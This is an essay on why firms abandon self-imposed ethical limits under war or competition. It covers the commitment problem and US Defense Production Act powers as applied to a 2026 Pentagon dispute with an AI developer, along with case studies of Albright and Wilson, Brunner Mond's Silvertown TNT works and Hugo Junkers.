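# When Firms Drop Their Own Ethical Limits Under War or Rivalry

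## Self-imposed limits and the pressures on them

Some firms set limits on what they will make, sell or disclose that go beyond what the law requires. A dye manufacturer may refuse to make poison gas, for example, or a telephone company may refuse to hand over its customers' messages without a court order. At various times since 1914, chemical, aerospace, telecom and computing firms have had to decide whether to keep such limits when their government was at war or a rival without the same limits began to gain ground. In 2026, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same decision.

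A self-imposed limit is a restriction that a firm places on its own products, customers or conduct beyond what the law requires. A company that will not export missiles without a licence is obeying the law, so outsiders learn little about its principles from the refusal. Some firms go further and declare a red line, a limit they say they will not cross whatever the consequences. A red line is a prediction about the firm's own behaviour, and outsiders can check it only when keeping to it would harm the firm.

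Firms have different reasons for restricting themselves, and the reasons give four kinds of limit:

- Moral: a firm makes no weapons, because its owners think it wrong.
- Safety: a firm runs no dangerous process near people's homes.
- Customer protection: a firm does not hand over its customers' messages.
- Reputational: a firm takes no profit from war work, so that nobody can call it a profiteer.

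A firm's reason for adopting a limit affects how that limit can give way. Managers can loosen a safety limit without renouncing it, by deciding that the risk is smaller than they had thought or that an emergency justifies taking more of it. They can secretly abandon a limit that protects customers. A reputational limit is only as strong as the public's disapproval, which war can reverse. A firm that stayed out of weapons work to protect its name may then find that staying out damages it. A moral limit should not depend on public opinion, but it does depend on who owns the firm.

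A limit under pressure can be held, narrowed, dropped or overridden. A limit held if it survived the pressure. A firm narrowed its limit if it cut it back, say from "no military work" to "no weapons", and dropped it if it gave it up. The state overrode a limit if it compelled the firm to act against it or replaced the firm's owner. Erosion covers narrowing and dropping, whether at once or by steps. Firms that yield to a threat before any order arrives are harder to classify. They have dropped their limits by their own decision, though perhaps under duress. The scheme excludes limits that were never tested, and these leave few records, which makes it difficult to compare cases.

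### How the pressure comes

The mildest form of pressure is an appeal to patriotism. A minister, an officer or the firm's own staff ask how it can stand aside while soldiers are short of what it makes. They often have a good argument, since the elected government, rather than a board of directors, is responsible for the country's defence. A commander also has reason to worry about a supplier who might object halfway through a campaign. If the appeal fails, the government can buy from another firm.

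A government can also compel firms by law. Courts can order a firm to disclose records, and in the United States the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the government make firms accept defence orders and fill them first. Some governments have even taken companies from their owners.

A government can also punish a firm outside the contract, so that the firm loses more than the business it turned down. A supply chain risk designation, a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security, can bar the firm's products from defence systems. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued in 2026 that blacklisting one company also shows many others what the government is willing to do. Officials can combine these methods. The Associated Press reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened the AI developer Anthropic with the loss of a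 contract, a supply chain risk designation and a Defense Production Act order in the same week.

Competition can weaken a firm's limits even without government pressure. A rival that takes the refused work gets the revenue, and perhaps the engineers and the influence over how customers use the technology, and the refusing firm's managers start to wonder whether they will still matter in five years. Sometimes the views inside the firm change, either because new owners arrive or because the existing ones see an invasion and decide they were wrong about weapons. It can be very hard for outsiders to tell a sincere change of mind from a calculated one.

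### The commitment problem

Suppose a firm refuses to sell one of its chemicals to the army. The refusal earns the firm $4 million a year, because some customers prefer a firm that refuses and good chemists will work there for less. Selling to the army would bring in $1 million of profit in a peacetime year and $40 million in a war year, when the army's demand jumps. War comes, say, in one year out of twenty.

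Over the twenty years, the limit costs an average of (19 × $1 million + 1 × $40 million) ÷ 20, or $2.95 million a year, and brings in $4 million a year. A board that considers the full twenty years, including the war, should adopt the limit and can do so in good faith.

In the war year, keeping the limit costs the firm $40 million and earns it $4 million, so dropping it saves $36 million. Customers may never trust the firm again, but the limit was worth only $1.05 million a year on average. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, losing that income forever is equivalent to losing about $21 million today. The firm still comes out $15 million ahead by breaking its word, and its directors can delete the limit in a single meeting, just as they adopted it.

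Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan made in advance is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Even before the war, customers who can make the same calculation have no reason to reward the promise. To make the promise believable, the firm would need a penalty for breaking it of more than $15 million on these figures, and the directors who can drop the limit must not be able to cancel the penalty as well. Alternatively, the firm could give someone else the power to veto the change.

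Real demand for weapons can jump quickly. In June 2026, President Trump used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to raise weapon supplies after war with Iran had strained American stocks of munitions, especially interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

The arithmetic is unfair to firms because it treats the limit as a way to buy goodwill. An owner who thinks the work is immoral may refuse the $40 million even if he would face no penalty for accepting it. The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that war changes what is right as well as what is profitable. A board that refused arms work in a quiet decade could honestly conclude that its reasons for refusing no longer hold, but a board that only wanted the money would give the same explanation.

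### "If we refuse, someone else will supply it"

A firm under pressure can also argue that if a competitor will fill the order anyway, refusing changes only who gets paid, and may make matters worse if the competitor is less careful.

This is true only to the extent that another firm is able and willing to supply what the first one refuses, in time and at a tolerable price and quality. If a firm withholds 1,000 tonnes of a chemical and its rivals make 900 tonnes more in response, the refusal has reduced the supply by 100 tonnes. If those rivals first need eighteen months to build a plant, the refusal removes the full 1,000 tonnes for that time, and in a war those months may be the ones that matter most. The argument is therefore strong when rivals have idle factories that can make the product, and weak when only one company has mastered the process.

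The argument that someone else will supply the product anyway proves less than it seems to, even where the facts support it. It deals only with consequences, and someone can think it wrong to make nerve gas without believing that refusing will reduce the world's supply. Firms can also make the argument true by believing it. Suppose five possible suppliers would each rather not sell, but all five sell because each expects the other four to. Each is right about the others, yet if all five refused, there would be no substitute supplier.

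If a government can buy a substitute elsewhere, it has little need to force a reluctant firm, and the firm can keep its limit. Officials have the strongest reason to compel the firm when there is no other source, because the refusal then denies the government something. The refusals that are easiest to sustain are therefore likely to be the ones that have the least effect.

### Section 101 of the Defense Production Act

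Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Its main power of compulsion is section 101, which gives the president two separate authorities, as worded in the United States Code's *Defense Production* (2015). He may give contracts, other than employment contracts, priority over all others if he considers them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and may require anyone he finds capable of performing them to accept them. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. Unlike an ordinary priority order, controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market requires him first to find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs otherwise without real hardship to civilian buyers.

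In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the priority power the act's workhorse and notes that the government uses it regularly, for software as well as hardware. Monsanto's herbicide orders during the Vietnam War came under the same act. Officials used the act's allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but have hardly used it since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

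Priority works through rated orders, which FEMA, the federal disaster agency, defines as contracts or orders supporting a national defence programme under section 101(a). Under *Priorities and Allocations*, a part of the federal purchasing rules, the two ratings are DX and DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated ones.

*Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), the Commerce Department's regulation for most goods and services in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a firm to accept every rated order and fill it regardless of its other commitments, unless a listed exception applies. The firm may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. It must answer in writing within fifteen working days for a DO order or ten for a DX order, and give reasons if it refuses. In some emergencies, the government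 can demand an answer within hours. A firm that cannot meet the delivery date must say so and offer the earliest date it can, and a conflict with an existing unrated order is not a valid excuse.

A firm may refuse an order outright on a few grounds, mainly that the buyer will not meet the firm's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", that the firm does not supply the item or perform the service, or that it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. The firm must apply these grounds equally to all its customers, and the Commerce Department can overrule any refusal.

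The regulation does not list conscience among the grounds for refusing an order. A firm can refuse to supply a product it has never made, under the rule on items it does not supply, but that rule does not cover a firm that sells a product to paint makers and refuses to sell it to the army, even if the firm's own policy forbids the sale. The regulation therefore protects limits on what a firm makes far more than limits on whom it sells to. Chemical companies and the US Army came close to testing this in 1990 over an ingredient of nerve gas.

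Wilfully disobeying an order under the act is a crime, punishable under section 103 by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Although the fine is trivial for a large company, the prison term matters to its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. If complying with an order makes a firm break its other contracts, the act protects it from damages.

The Defense Production Act has always had an expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. A stopgap law in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the latest one from September 30 to December 11, 2026. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act by five years and limit the section 101 powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Senate had no matching bill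 by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### Changing a product or its terms

Nobody seriously disputes that the government can use section 101 to have its orders for a product already on sale filled first. Lawyers disagree about whether the government can also use it to make a firm supply something different. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. Baker himself thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and did not. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court has lately been suspicious of agencies that find sweeping powers in ambiguous statutes.

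With AI, it is unclear what counts as a different product. Developers sell access to their models under a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with them. The government might instead insist on a clause allowing "any lawful use". Officials could argue that the product is unchanged because the model itself is identical, and that the president may allocate services on whatever conditions he chooses. The developer could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted version to nobody. The regulation partly supports the developer, because it lets a seller turn away a buyer who rejects its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that had already waived its policy for another customer would have a much weaker case. Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a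 slam dunk". Rozenshtein gives the government a slight edge because the language on allocation is so broad.

An order to retrain the model to remove restraints the developer had trained into it would be harder to defend, since the result looks much more like a new product. The government could cite the definition of "services" in the Defense Production Act (DPA), which includes the development of critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that the government wanted an authority Congress had chosen not to grant. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a law for filling procedural gaps, whereas the DPA expressly grants a power to compel, so the government would have a stronger starting position today. The developer could also claim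 that training a model is a form of speech, which the First Amendment protects from compulsion, but the courts have not settled that question.

A firm that wanted to test such an order in court would probably comply under protest, to avoid prosecution, and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. But the dispute may never reach a court. Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can be enough leverage, and if a firm gives in to a threat, there is no order for a court to review.

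## Two British chemical firms in the First World War

In 1915 the British government could take over a factory under the Defence of the Realm Act of August 1914, so it could often get what it wanted from a firm by asking. Ministers at first used the power unevenly. Then the army in France ran short of shells. Industry was making too few, and many of them failed to explode, according to Historic England's *The Silvertown Tragedy* (2017). The scandal brought down the government in May 1915, and the new coalition set up a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George, which began converting existing factories to war work.

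Two of the chemical firms that took on such work that summer had reasons to refuse. Some of the owners of Albright and Wilson, which made phosphorus, believed that all war was wrong. Brunner Mond, which made soda, said afterwards that its managers had thought the work too dangerous to do among houses.

### Quaker owners and the peace testimony

Arthur Albright and John Edward Wilson, two Birmingham Quakers who became brothers-in-law, founded their firm in the 1850s. By the early twentieth century most of its phosphorus went into matches. When the firm became a limited company in 1892, the two families held all the shares, and by 1914 the founders' sons ran it. The firm had a works at Oldbury, near Birmingham, and subsidiaries at Niagara Falls and in Quebec, and it sold phosphorus to countries including Sweden and Japan.

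Quakers, the members of the Religious Society of Friends, call a principle they try to live by a "testimony". Their peace testimony, which dates from the seventeenth century, is a refusal to take part in war. In 1912 British Quakers broadened it to include a commitment to peace as well as a refusal to fight. The Society as a body held to it when war came, but nearly a third of young Quaker men enlisted. The testimony did not settle what a Quaker who owned part of a chemical works should do with it, and the directors of Albright and Wilson disagreed about this.

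Eight men usually attended board meetings. William Arthur Albright, chairman since 1903, was a lifelong and active Quaker who wanted no part in the war. His cousin Henry Lloyd Wilson, who had presided over the Quakers' national assembly, felt the same. Kenneth Henry Wilson, from the next generation, was also an active Quaker, but he was willing to stay while the firm made munitions. Some of the other family members had little to do with Quaker worship by then, and one of them, the Member of Parliament John William Wilson, went to an Anglican church at least occasionally. Richard Threlfall, a physicist and engineer who had joined the firm in 1899 and led its technical work, was not a Quaker.

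The firm's limit therefore depended largely on what its chairman would tolerate, and by March 1915 he was already letting it supply the Admiralty with phosphate of calcium, presumably for the war. William Arthur thought that everybody in the country was indirectly and unavoidably involved in the fighting, but he objected to taking part directly by making weapons.

### May to July 1915

The war had hurt the firm's trade from the start. Foreign orders fell in August 1914, and most of the plants closed on Mondays and Saturdays, although the directors laid nobody off. In December they wrote off a large debt that a German company owed them. By March they were looking for new products, and soon began making zinc and baking powder.

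On 20 May 1915 the War Trade Department banned the export of phosphorus without a licence, except to British colonies and protectorates. German troops had released chlorine gas at Ypres four weeks earlier, and officials presumably wanted to keep the ingredients of chemical weapons from the enemy. The ban threatened sales to neutral and friendly countries, which the war had hardly affected until then. Two days before the ban took effect, Threlfall had replied to a mother who hoped the firm might find work for her son. He told her that every decent young man was doing something for his country and that his own three sons were on service, and implied that her son should serve too.

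On 1 June the management committee discussed the ban and heard that another chemical company wanted large quantities of white phosphorus for government war use. At the board meeting that afternoon, William Arthur gave £500 to the company's pension fund, "by way of defence to himself from war transactions", according to the minutes. The gift may have eased his conscience about the money, but the firm still sold the phosphorus.

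Later that month the Ministry of Munitions appointed Threlfall to a committee advising the War Office on the country's capacity for chemical warfare. William Arthur warned that he would leave if the firm helped with experiments. The other directors told Threlfall to do as he liked, and Threlfall expected the chairman to leave. He wrote that "the rest of us can't see why the Germans should kill our chaps" with gas and acid while the British made no reply.

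Threlfall's argument was serious because the German army had used gas first, it was killing the sons of people he knew, and phosphorus could make smokescreens to hide soldiers as well as grenades to burn the enemy. But he exaggerated the agreement among "the rest of us", because Henry Lloyd Wilson shared the chairman's view.

Money was also running short. The firm could no longer quote a price to one of its Danish customers, and by July the export ban had stopped most of its business. Officials granted a few licences, including one to supply the French government for war purposes. On 22 June Threlfall reported a direct request for large quantities of phosphorus for the war. The same day, the board found it could not afford the half-yearly dividend on the ordinary shares. William Arthur came to the committee meeting, but his brother George Stacey Albright signed the minutes in his place.

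The government had closed the firm's foreign markets and was now offering to buy the phosphorus the firm could no longer export. This need not have been deliberate, but the export ban made the commitment problem worse by removing civilian income that might have let the firm afford to refuse. The only penalty for breaking the limit was the chairman's departure, which the other directors were prepared to accept.

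On 6 July William Arthur wrote to a colleague at one of the subsidiaries that the government was pressing the firm to supply "horrors" in response to German chlorine. "This direct taking part in the affair is more than I can stand," he wrote. He resigned as chairman and director that day, and Henry Lloyd Wilson resigned four days later. A notice at the works, which the Quaker magazine *The Friend* printed at the end of the month, explained that both men believed all war was wrong.

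The board met on 27 July, recorded its regret and kept their places open in case they wished to return. John William Wilson became chairman. At the same meeting the directors agreed to invest some of the firm's money in war loans, which helped pay for the fighting and paid attractive interest.

The directors themselves decided to drop the firm's ethical limit before anyone had ordered it to make munitions, although the government had put pressure on its trade and asked for its help.

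### After the pacifists left

The government placed its first munitions order with the firm in August 1915. It wanted 350,000 grenades filled with amorphous phosphorus, the less reactive red form, and expected 20,000 a week. The firm extended its furnace house and imported some phosphorus from its American subsidiary. By September the ministry was asking for about as much phosphorus as the firm made for all its other customers combined.

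On 31 January 1916 Albright and Wilson became a controlled establishment, under the ministry's supervision. Officials intervened in wages and prices and decided which foreign companies the firm could trade with. They objected, for example, to a pay rise for the men in the gas plant. By early 1918 the managers feared a glut and asked to make slightly less phosphorus at Oldbury, but the ministry refused.

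A pacifist board might not have kept the firm out of munitions for long. Grace's Guide's *H. M. Explosive Factories* lists several private works that the government nationalised during the war. The first was a TNT factory in North Wales, taken over in July 1915, the month William Arthur resigned. If he had persuaded the other directors to refuse munitions work, the government could have taken over their factory too.

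William Arthur found it hard to separate himself from the business. In February 1916 the board heard that he would remain chairman of the pension fund but had returned his dividend. His ordinary shares went to Threlfall, who invented a grenade filled with phosphorus and petrol. Giving up the shares kept William Arthur from profiting from the war, but ordinary shares usually carry votes, and his had gone to the director most committed to weapons work.

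The firm's profits rose by about £20,000 in 1915, to more than £100,000, and reached £190,930 in 1916, of which about £75,000 went in tax. By 1918 they had fallen back to roughly their pre-war level, and then the orders stopped. The firm had around 500 tons of phosphorus in stock and had to buy back up to 1,000 tons more from the government, partly to keep it off the market. Its main match-making customer in Sweden had turned to a French supplier, and Sweden had begun to produce its own phosphorus. In March 1919 the firm stopped making phosphorus at Oldbury for at least a year, and in 1921 it lost £22,000.

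Munitions work of some kind continued until at least 1926, under an agreement that the government would get its phosphorus only from the firm. Kenneth Henry Wilson, still a Quaker, helped to oversee the negotiations. In 1915 the directors could point to a desperate war and to a government that could have taken the works from them, but in the 1920s their reason was a shortage of customers. The later work is therefore better evidence that the firm had dropped its limit for good.

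The board had overruled William Arthur while he was still its chairman, so the resignations did not cause the first decision. They mattered more to what the firm did next, because with him and Henry Lloyd Wilson gone, nobody of the same standing was left to oppose the war loans, the weapons research or the peacetime contracts. Threlfall and the works manager, Charles David Sykes, neither of whom was a Quaker, gained influence as the war went on. The board invited William Arthur back as chairman in March 1919, and he declined in November. He took back most of his shares in 1920, apparently to sell them, since he was offering them to other people within days.

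The war divided other Quaker businesses too. William Stephens Clark, chairman of the rug makers Clark, Son & Morland, and Roger Clark, a director, had resigned by February 1916, almost certainly because the firm was making gloves for workers in ammunition factories. Allan Richard Baker's family firm, Baker and Sons, which built bread-making machinery, had started to make shells. He thought taking part in the war was a national duty, so he left the Society of Friends and stayed with the company, becoming its chairman in 1918.

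### TNT at Silvertown

Brunner Mond objected to where the government wanted the work done, not to working on explosives, which its chemists were already doing. The army's standard shell filling was amatol, four parts ammonium nitrate to one part TNT. Crude TNT came from America and several British works with different impurities and melting points, so someone had to bring it up to one standard.

H. A. Humphrey, an engineer who organised this for the government, found that the best pre-war process needed more care than unskilled wartime workers could give it. He recalled in a 1939 article, reprinted in Greenwich Industrial History's *Silvertown Explosion* (2019), that he asked Brunner Mond for help, and the firm lent him its chief chemist, Francis Freeth, and a colleague. In Freeth's process, workers melted the crude TNT, dissolved it in hot alcohol and cooled the solution under vacuum, so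 that purer TNT crystallised out. The process was quick, but it exposed a high explosive to heat and a flammable liquid.

On 5 June 1915 officials called Brunner Mond to a conference about using the process on a large scale. The firm had a works at Silvertown, among the docks of east London, where it had stopped making caustic soda in 1912. About 3,000 people lived nearby, according to The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. The nearest rows of workers' cottages were 200 yards away, and the neighbouring wharves held oil and varnish. The plant began purifying TNT in September and treated about nine tons a day, enough for some 45 tons of amatol.

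It broke no law by doing so. TNT is much more stable than gunpowder, and in 1910 the government had exempted it from the Explosives Act of 1875, which regulated where explosives factories could stand and how they had to operate. A refusal to handle TNT at Silvertown would therefore have been a self-imposed limit. The inquiry into the disaster listed 29 earlier fires or accidental detonations involving TNT. One of them, at Ardeer in Scotland, killed a person in 1915. A committee that investigated it recommended ending the exemption, but the government kept it.

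Meanwhile Brunner Mond's chemists had improved the process again, and the government asked the firm to design and staff a central plant that could purify TNT from every producer. They chose Gadbrook, near Northwich in Cheshire, well away from crowded streets. The builders used steel and concrete to leave little that could burn, and spread the plant over a quarter of a mile. It opened in February 1916, according to Grace's Guide, and worked faster than Silvertown. Two employees once put out a fire that could have destroyed the plant, but an explosion there would have killed far fewer people than one at Silvertown.

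Silvertown kept running for another eleven months. On the evening of 19 January 1917 a fire broke out high in the building, around the pot in which workers melted the TNT. Within four or five minutes the TNT in the pot exploded, along with the rest of the stock. The total was 53 tons, nearly six days' work for the plant. The blast killed 73 people, injured more than 400 and damaged up to 70,000 buildings. Fewer than forty people were working in the TNT plant, and most of the dead were local residents, including children. Andrea Angel, the plant's chief chemist, died while dealing with the fire.

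### Did Brunner Mond object?

Historians mostly describe the firm as unwilling. According to London Museum's *Silvertown 1917*, it resisted a government order to produce TNT. A county history of Essex on British History Online attributes the change to government pressure, and Historic England says the managers agreed reluctantly.

Brunner Mond itself gave the plainest statement of the objection. In an account it published in 1923, quoted by The Conversation, the firm claimed to have "strongly expressed their reluctance" to do such dangerous work in a crowded district, and to have consented because the need was so urgent. By then the explosion had killed 73 people, and an official inquiry had blamed the company for negligence in a report that the government was keeping secret. The company had an obvious interest in being remembered as having warned against the site.

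Humphrey remembered no warning, and his account mentions no objection on safety grounds. He wrote that the firm's officials agreed at the June conference to convert the plant, despite the trade they would lose. That loss may have been small, because part of the works had stood idle since 1912. But Humphrey was writing twenty-four years later about a scheme he had helped to run, and he was wrong about at least one important point. He thought investigators had proved that a self-igniting dust caused the fire, whereas *East London Explosion*, a 1917 newspaper report kept by Papers Past, shows that the inquiry concluded the evidence could not settle the cause.

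The most quoted testimony is Freeth's, published in *New Scientist* in 1964. He called his own process "manifestly very dangerous" and recalled writing to Silvertown every month to warn that the plant would explode sooner or later, and being told that it was worth the risk. A bracketed note in Historic England's version attributes that answer to the Ministry of Munitions, but the fuller quotation on British History Online has no attribution. Freeth worked at the firm's laboratory in Cheshire and was writing to another of its sites, so the reply could have come from Brunner Mond's managers. He was also recalling, nearly fifty years later, warnings about a plant that was already running, so his account tells us little about what the firm said before it agreed.

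Lord Moulton, the judge who ran the government's explosives supply, is a more useful witness for the company because he had no need to protect it. He knew that the plant endangered civilians, and he later explained that the government had in effect requisitioned it because "we could see no other way of obtaining purifying works" in time. Soon after the disaster, in April 1917, a junior minister similarly told the Commons that the emergency had forced the government to use every available facility, sometimes unavoidably in populated places. He said that the Minister of Munitions accepted full responsibility (Hansard, 1917). The government eventually paid about £3 million in compensation, including £185,000 to Brunner Mond, although it had first promised to meet claims "without admitting liability", according to another parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard.

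Moulton and the ministers confirm that the government pressed hard for Silvertown, but not that the company objected. It probably did express some unease, since its chemists understood the process better than anyone, but the only evidence that it resisted strongly is its own account, published when it had a reputation to repair. If the June conference was a negotiation, Brunner Mond dropped its limit under pressure, but if Moulton's description was literally true, the government overrode the company. The government had already done this at Rainham in Essex, where it commandeered a chemical works for the same task early in the war.

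Moulton's explanation also fits 1915 better than 1917, because once Gadbrook was open the government had another way of purifying TNT. Closing Silvertown would still have deprived the army of nine tons of TNT a day when both plants were working at full capacity, and a minister could reasonably have weighed soldiers' need for shells against the risk to the people of east London. But that is a different argument from having no alternative. The firm could have agreed in 1915 to use Silvertown only until a safer plant was ready, but Humphrey mentions no such condition.

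The inquiry judged Silvertown totally unsuitable for an explosives factory and found Brunner Mond negligent. Three weeks before the explosion, a government inspection had found TNT lying on the floor around a hopper, and metal tools, which can strike sparks, in the TNT building. Barrels of crude TNT often arrived broken, and nobody checked the contents before melting them. The firm also stored TNT in the building where it purified it. The committee concluded that "a disaster of this magnitude might have been avoided" if the firm had kept storage and purification apart, as the Newham Recorder quotes the report.

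Some of this was outside the company's control, since part of the TNT was in railway wagons waiting for transport. The ministry also knew enough to worry, since the papers listed under The National Archives' *Precautions against explosions, fires, etc., at Brunner Mond T.N.T. works* begin in November 1916, two months before the explosion. But the managers did not need the ministry's permission to sweep the floor or ban metal tools. If they had argued in 1915 that the place was too dangerous, they had more reason than most to be careful once they were working there. Their conduct suggests that after consenting they came to regard the danger as the government's responsibility. It does not prove that their reluctance was invented, because pressure for output can make people careless about dangers they understand.

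The inquiry recommended bringing TNT under the Explosives Act. The government did so in August 1917, after an explosion at another TNT factory, at Hooley Hill near Manchester, killed more than 40 people. From then on, a new TNT plant needed a licence and a safety check, whether or not the company running it objected to the site.

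## Junkers and the choices open to German firms after 1933

The British government could have seized Albright and Wilson's works in 1915, but the directors agreed to make munitions, so it didn't need to. In 1933 the Nazi government did take a company from its owner, the German aircraft maker Hugo Junkers. Most of the evidence is against the popular story that he lost it because he would not help Germany rearm. In the version given by Grace's Guide's *Hugo Junkers*, he declined to take part in rearmament and the Nazis then threatened him with prison for high treason. The Local's *The German who built planes out of metal* calls him a "socialist pacifist". If the story were true, the state would have overridden a moral limit by replacing the owner who held it.

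### From insolvency to house arrest

Junkers was an engineer and former professor who made his money from gas water heaters and spent it on research. He built a group of companies in Dessau, south-west of Berlin, around his all-metal aircraft. By 1931 the group could no longer afford the research. Its engine company owed 3.5 million marks to a subcontractor, Borsig, which was itself in trouble. In March 1932 Junkers stopped paying wages and asked for insolvency proceedings. Time's *Aeronautics* reported that the aircraft company had $5.2 million in assets and $3.1 million in liabilities, but that the assets were frozen.

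Richard Byers (2002), in *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany*, describes what followed, using the firm's archive and Lutz Budrass's study of the German aircraft industry. The Transport Ministry, a major creditor whose aviation officials were secretly helping the army to rearm, withheld payments and subsidies until Hugo Junkers accepted new managers. In November 1932 he sold the water-heater business to Bosch for three million marks. He kept most of the shares in the aircraft and engine companies. He also kept the patents. The creditors expected him to transfer them, but he would not do so without payment.

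Army planners wanted the patents so that many factories could mass-produce the best designs under licence. They had adopted this aim under the Weimar Republic, so Hitler's government inherited both the plan and the quarrel when he became chancellor in January 1933.

Erhard Milch, a former employee of the Junkers firm, became the new government's state secretary for aviation, under Hermann Göring. On 10 March 1933 Milch demanded Hugo Junkers's patents and the removal of several employees Milch considered security risks. Junkers refused. Two weeks later the Dessau police arrested his chosen successor, his son-in-law and one of his engineers, accusing them of organising communist cells. Junkers resigned from management in April. The public prosecutor then began looking into treason charges against other employees, including Junkers's son Klaus, and on 2 June Junkers signed over the patents.

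The Air Ministry now wanted the shares as well. At a meeting on 3 October, legal experts warned Milch that a treason charge against Junkers would be invalid, but he went ahead. On 17 October police brought Junkers, who was 74, from Bavaria to Dessau for a meeting at eight in the evening. The president of the local chamber of commerce told him that criminal proceedings would start in the morning unless he agreed to terms that night. At two in the morning Junkers gave up 51 per cent of the aircraft company.

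He still refused to sell the rest. In February 1934 police confined him to the Bavarian village where he lived, cut off his telephone and forbade him to see his lawyers or his son. That summer the Reich Supreme Court declined to hear the treason case for lack of evidence, and it looked as though he might get his company back. The Air Ministry responded by having the law changed so that the state could take over aircraft firms for "reasonable compensation". Junkers died of a heart attack on 3 February 1935, his seventy-sixth birthday. In April his widow sold the remaining shares for nine million marks, and the patents and licences for another three and a half million. The family had formally sold everything, but the Deutsches Museum, which holds the firm's papers, describes what happened in 1933 as expropriation.

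Heinrich Koppenberg, a manager from the steel industry, replaced Junkers as chairman and turned Junkers's craft workshops into a mass-production plant. The government kept the Junkers name because of its reputation abroad. By 1938 the company had 43,000 workers, far more than any other German aircraft maker. It built the Stuka dive-bomber and the Ju 88, which bombed British cities. The historian Peter Hayes (1998) lists the company among the worst users of camp and ghetto labour by the end of 1944.

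### Was Junkers a pacifist?

Junkers supplied the German army with aircraft, field kitchens, grenades and detonators in the First World War. In 1916 he wrote the War Ministry a series of long letters asking for more support. He argued that his metal aircraft were almost invulnerable and that relatively unskilled workers could build them cheaply. In March 1917 he received an order for fifty planes with armoured cockpits, designed to fly low over the trenches and attack enemy troops. The letters are strong evidence against the story that he was a pacifist, because in them he asked the army for work.

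After the war the Treaty of Versailles restricted German aircraft production, so the army arranged for Junkers to open a factory at Fili, near Moscow, without telling most of the German government. The venture lost money, and Junkers became desperate and told other government departments about it. In 1926 he released details of the army's dealings with the Soviet Union. He had joined the scheme willingly, and he exposed it because the army would not give him enough money, not because he opposed secret rearmament on principle.

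On 13 February 1933 Göring told Junkers that he planned a massive expansion of military aviation. Junkers said he was ready to serve the state's needs and again promised to hand over the patents. He told the prosecutor much the same in October, but by then he was under threat and would probably have said so whatever he believed. The February statement is better evidence of his views because he made it before the arrests, although he was hoping for government orders.

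The popular account has some basis. Junkers belonged to the liberal German Democratic Party, hired communist writers and painters for his advertising department, and wrote in his diary that the business belonged to everyone who worked in it. He also disliked letting the military into his research, and in 1931 one of his executives had to urge him to cooperate more closely with the Defence Ministry. But he complained that the military's requirements held back good design and that the Moscow affair had destroyed trust on both sides, and neither complaint is an objection to making weapons.

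Junkers was defending his independence and the price of his patents. He was not imposing a limit of his own on what his companies made or whom they sold it to. The state certainly forced him out as owner, but he had not refused to arm Germany.

### Why the Air Ministry removed him

Officials had thought Junkers unreliable since the First World War, when he resisted changes to his designs and the army pushed him into an unsuccessful merger with another aircraft maker, Anthony Fokker. In 1933 many of the officials who had dealt with him over the factory near Moscow moved to the new Air Ministry. They were about to give private companies a large part in rearmament, and they feared another failure like that factory. According to Byers, Budrass and the East German historian Günter Schmitt both say the ministry removed him ultimately because it lacked confidence in the firm's leadership.

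Historians disagree about how much of this Berlin planned. Schmitt saw a coordinated attack by the fascist state. Budrass found that Nazis in Dessau had started their own campaign to get control of the town's largest employer, and that the Air Ministry wanted the company for a national programme. Byers holds Junkers himself partly responsible, because he kept spending heavily on research after his managers warned that the group could not afford it.

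In 1932 the officials, as creditors, could reasonably insist on new managers before paying Junkers again, because he depended on public money and the state had already rescued him once, in 1926. But by the end of that year the aircraft factory was making a small profit under those managers, and in June 1933 Junkers signed over the patents. The ministry might still have doubted that he could run a mass-production plant, but that doubt did not justify threatening him with a treason charge that its own legal advisers thought baseless.

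### Could other firms refuse?

Junkers may have had less choice than most German firms. The economic historians Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that firms still had "ample scope" to make their own production and investment plans, despite rationing and licensing. They write that the state generally respected freedom of contract, even in war-related projects. Officials let firms choose among several kinds of contract, partly because they believed that private owners had stronger reasons to be efficient. A firm that doubted whether a new plant would be profitable could therefore hold out for better terms or turn the project down. If this is right, most of the firms that armed Germany did so because they liked the terms, and their managers could not fairly say afterwards that they had no choice.

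Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, accepts that the regime preferred inducements to force, but thinks a few spectacular uses of force made the inducements harder to refuse. The first was the forced sale of Junkers's company. In 1934 the government compelled private companies to finance a new producer of synthetic fuel. In 1937 it in effect confiscated iron ore fields from the steel industry to supply a state-owned works named after Göring. The steel companies resisted until Göring threatened to use the laws against economic sabotage on their leaders.

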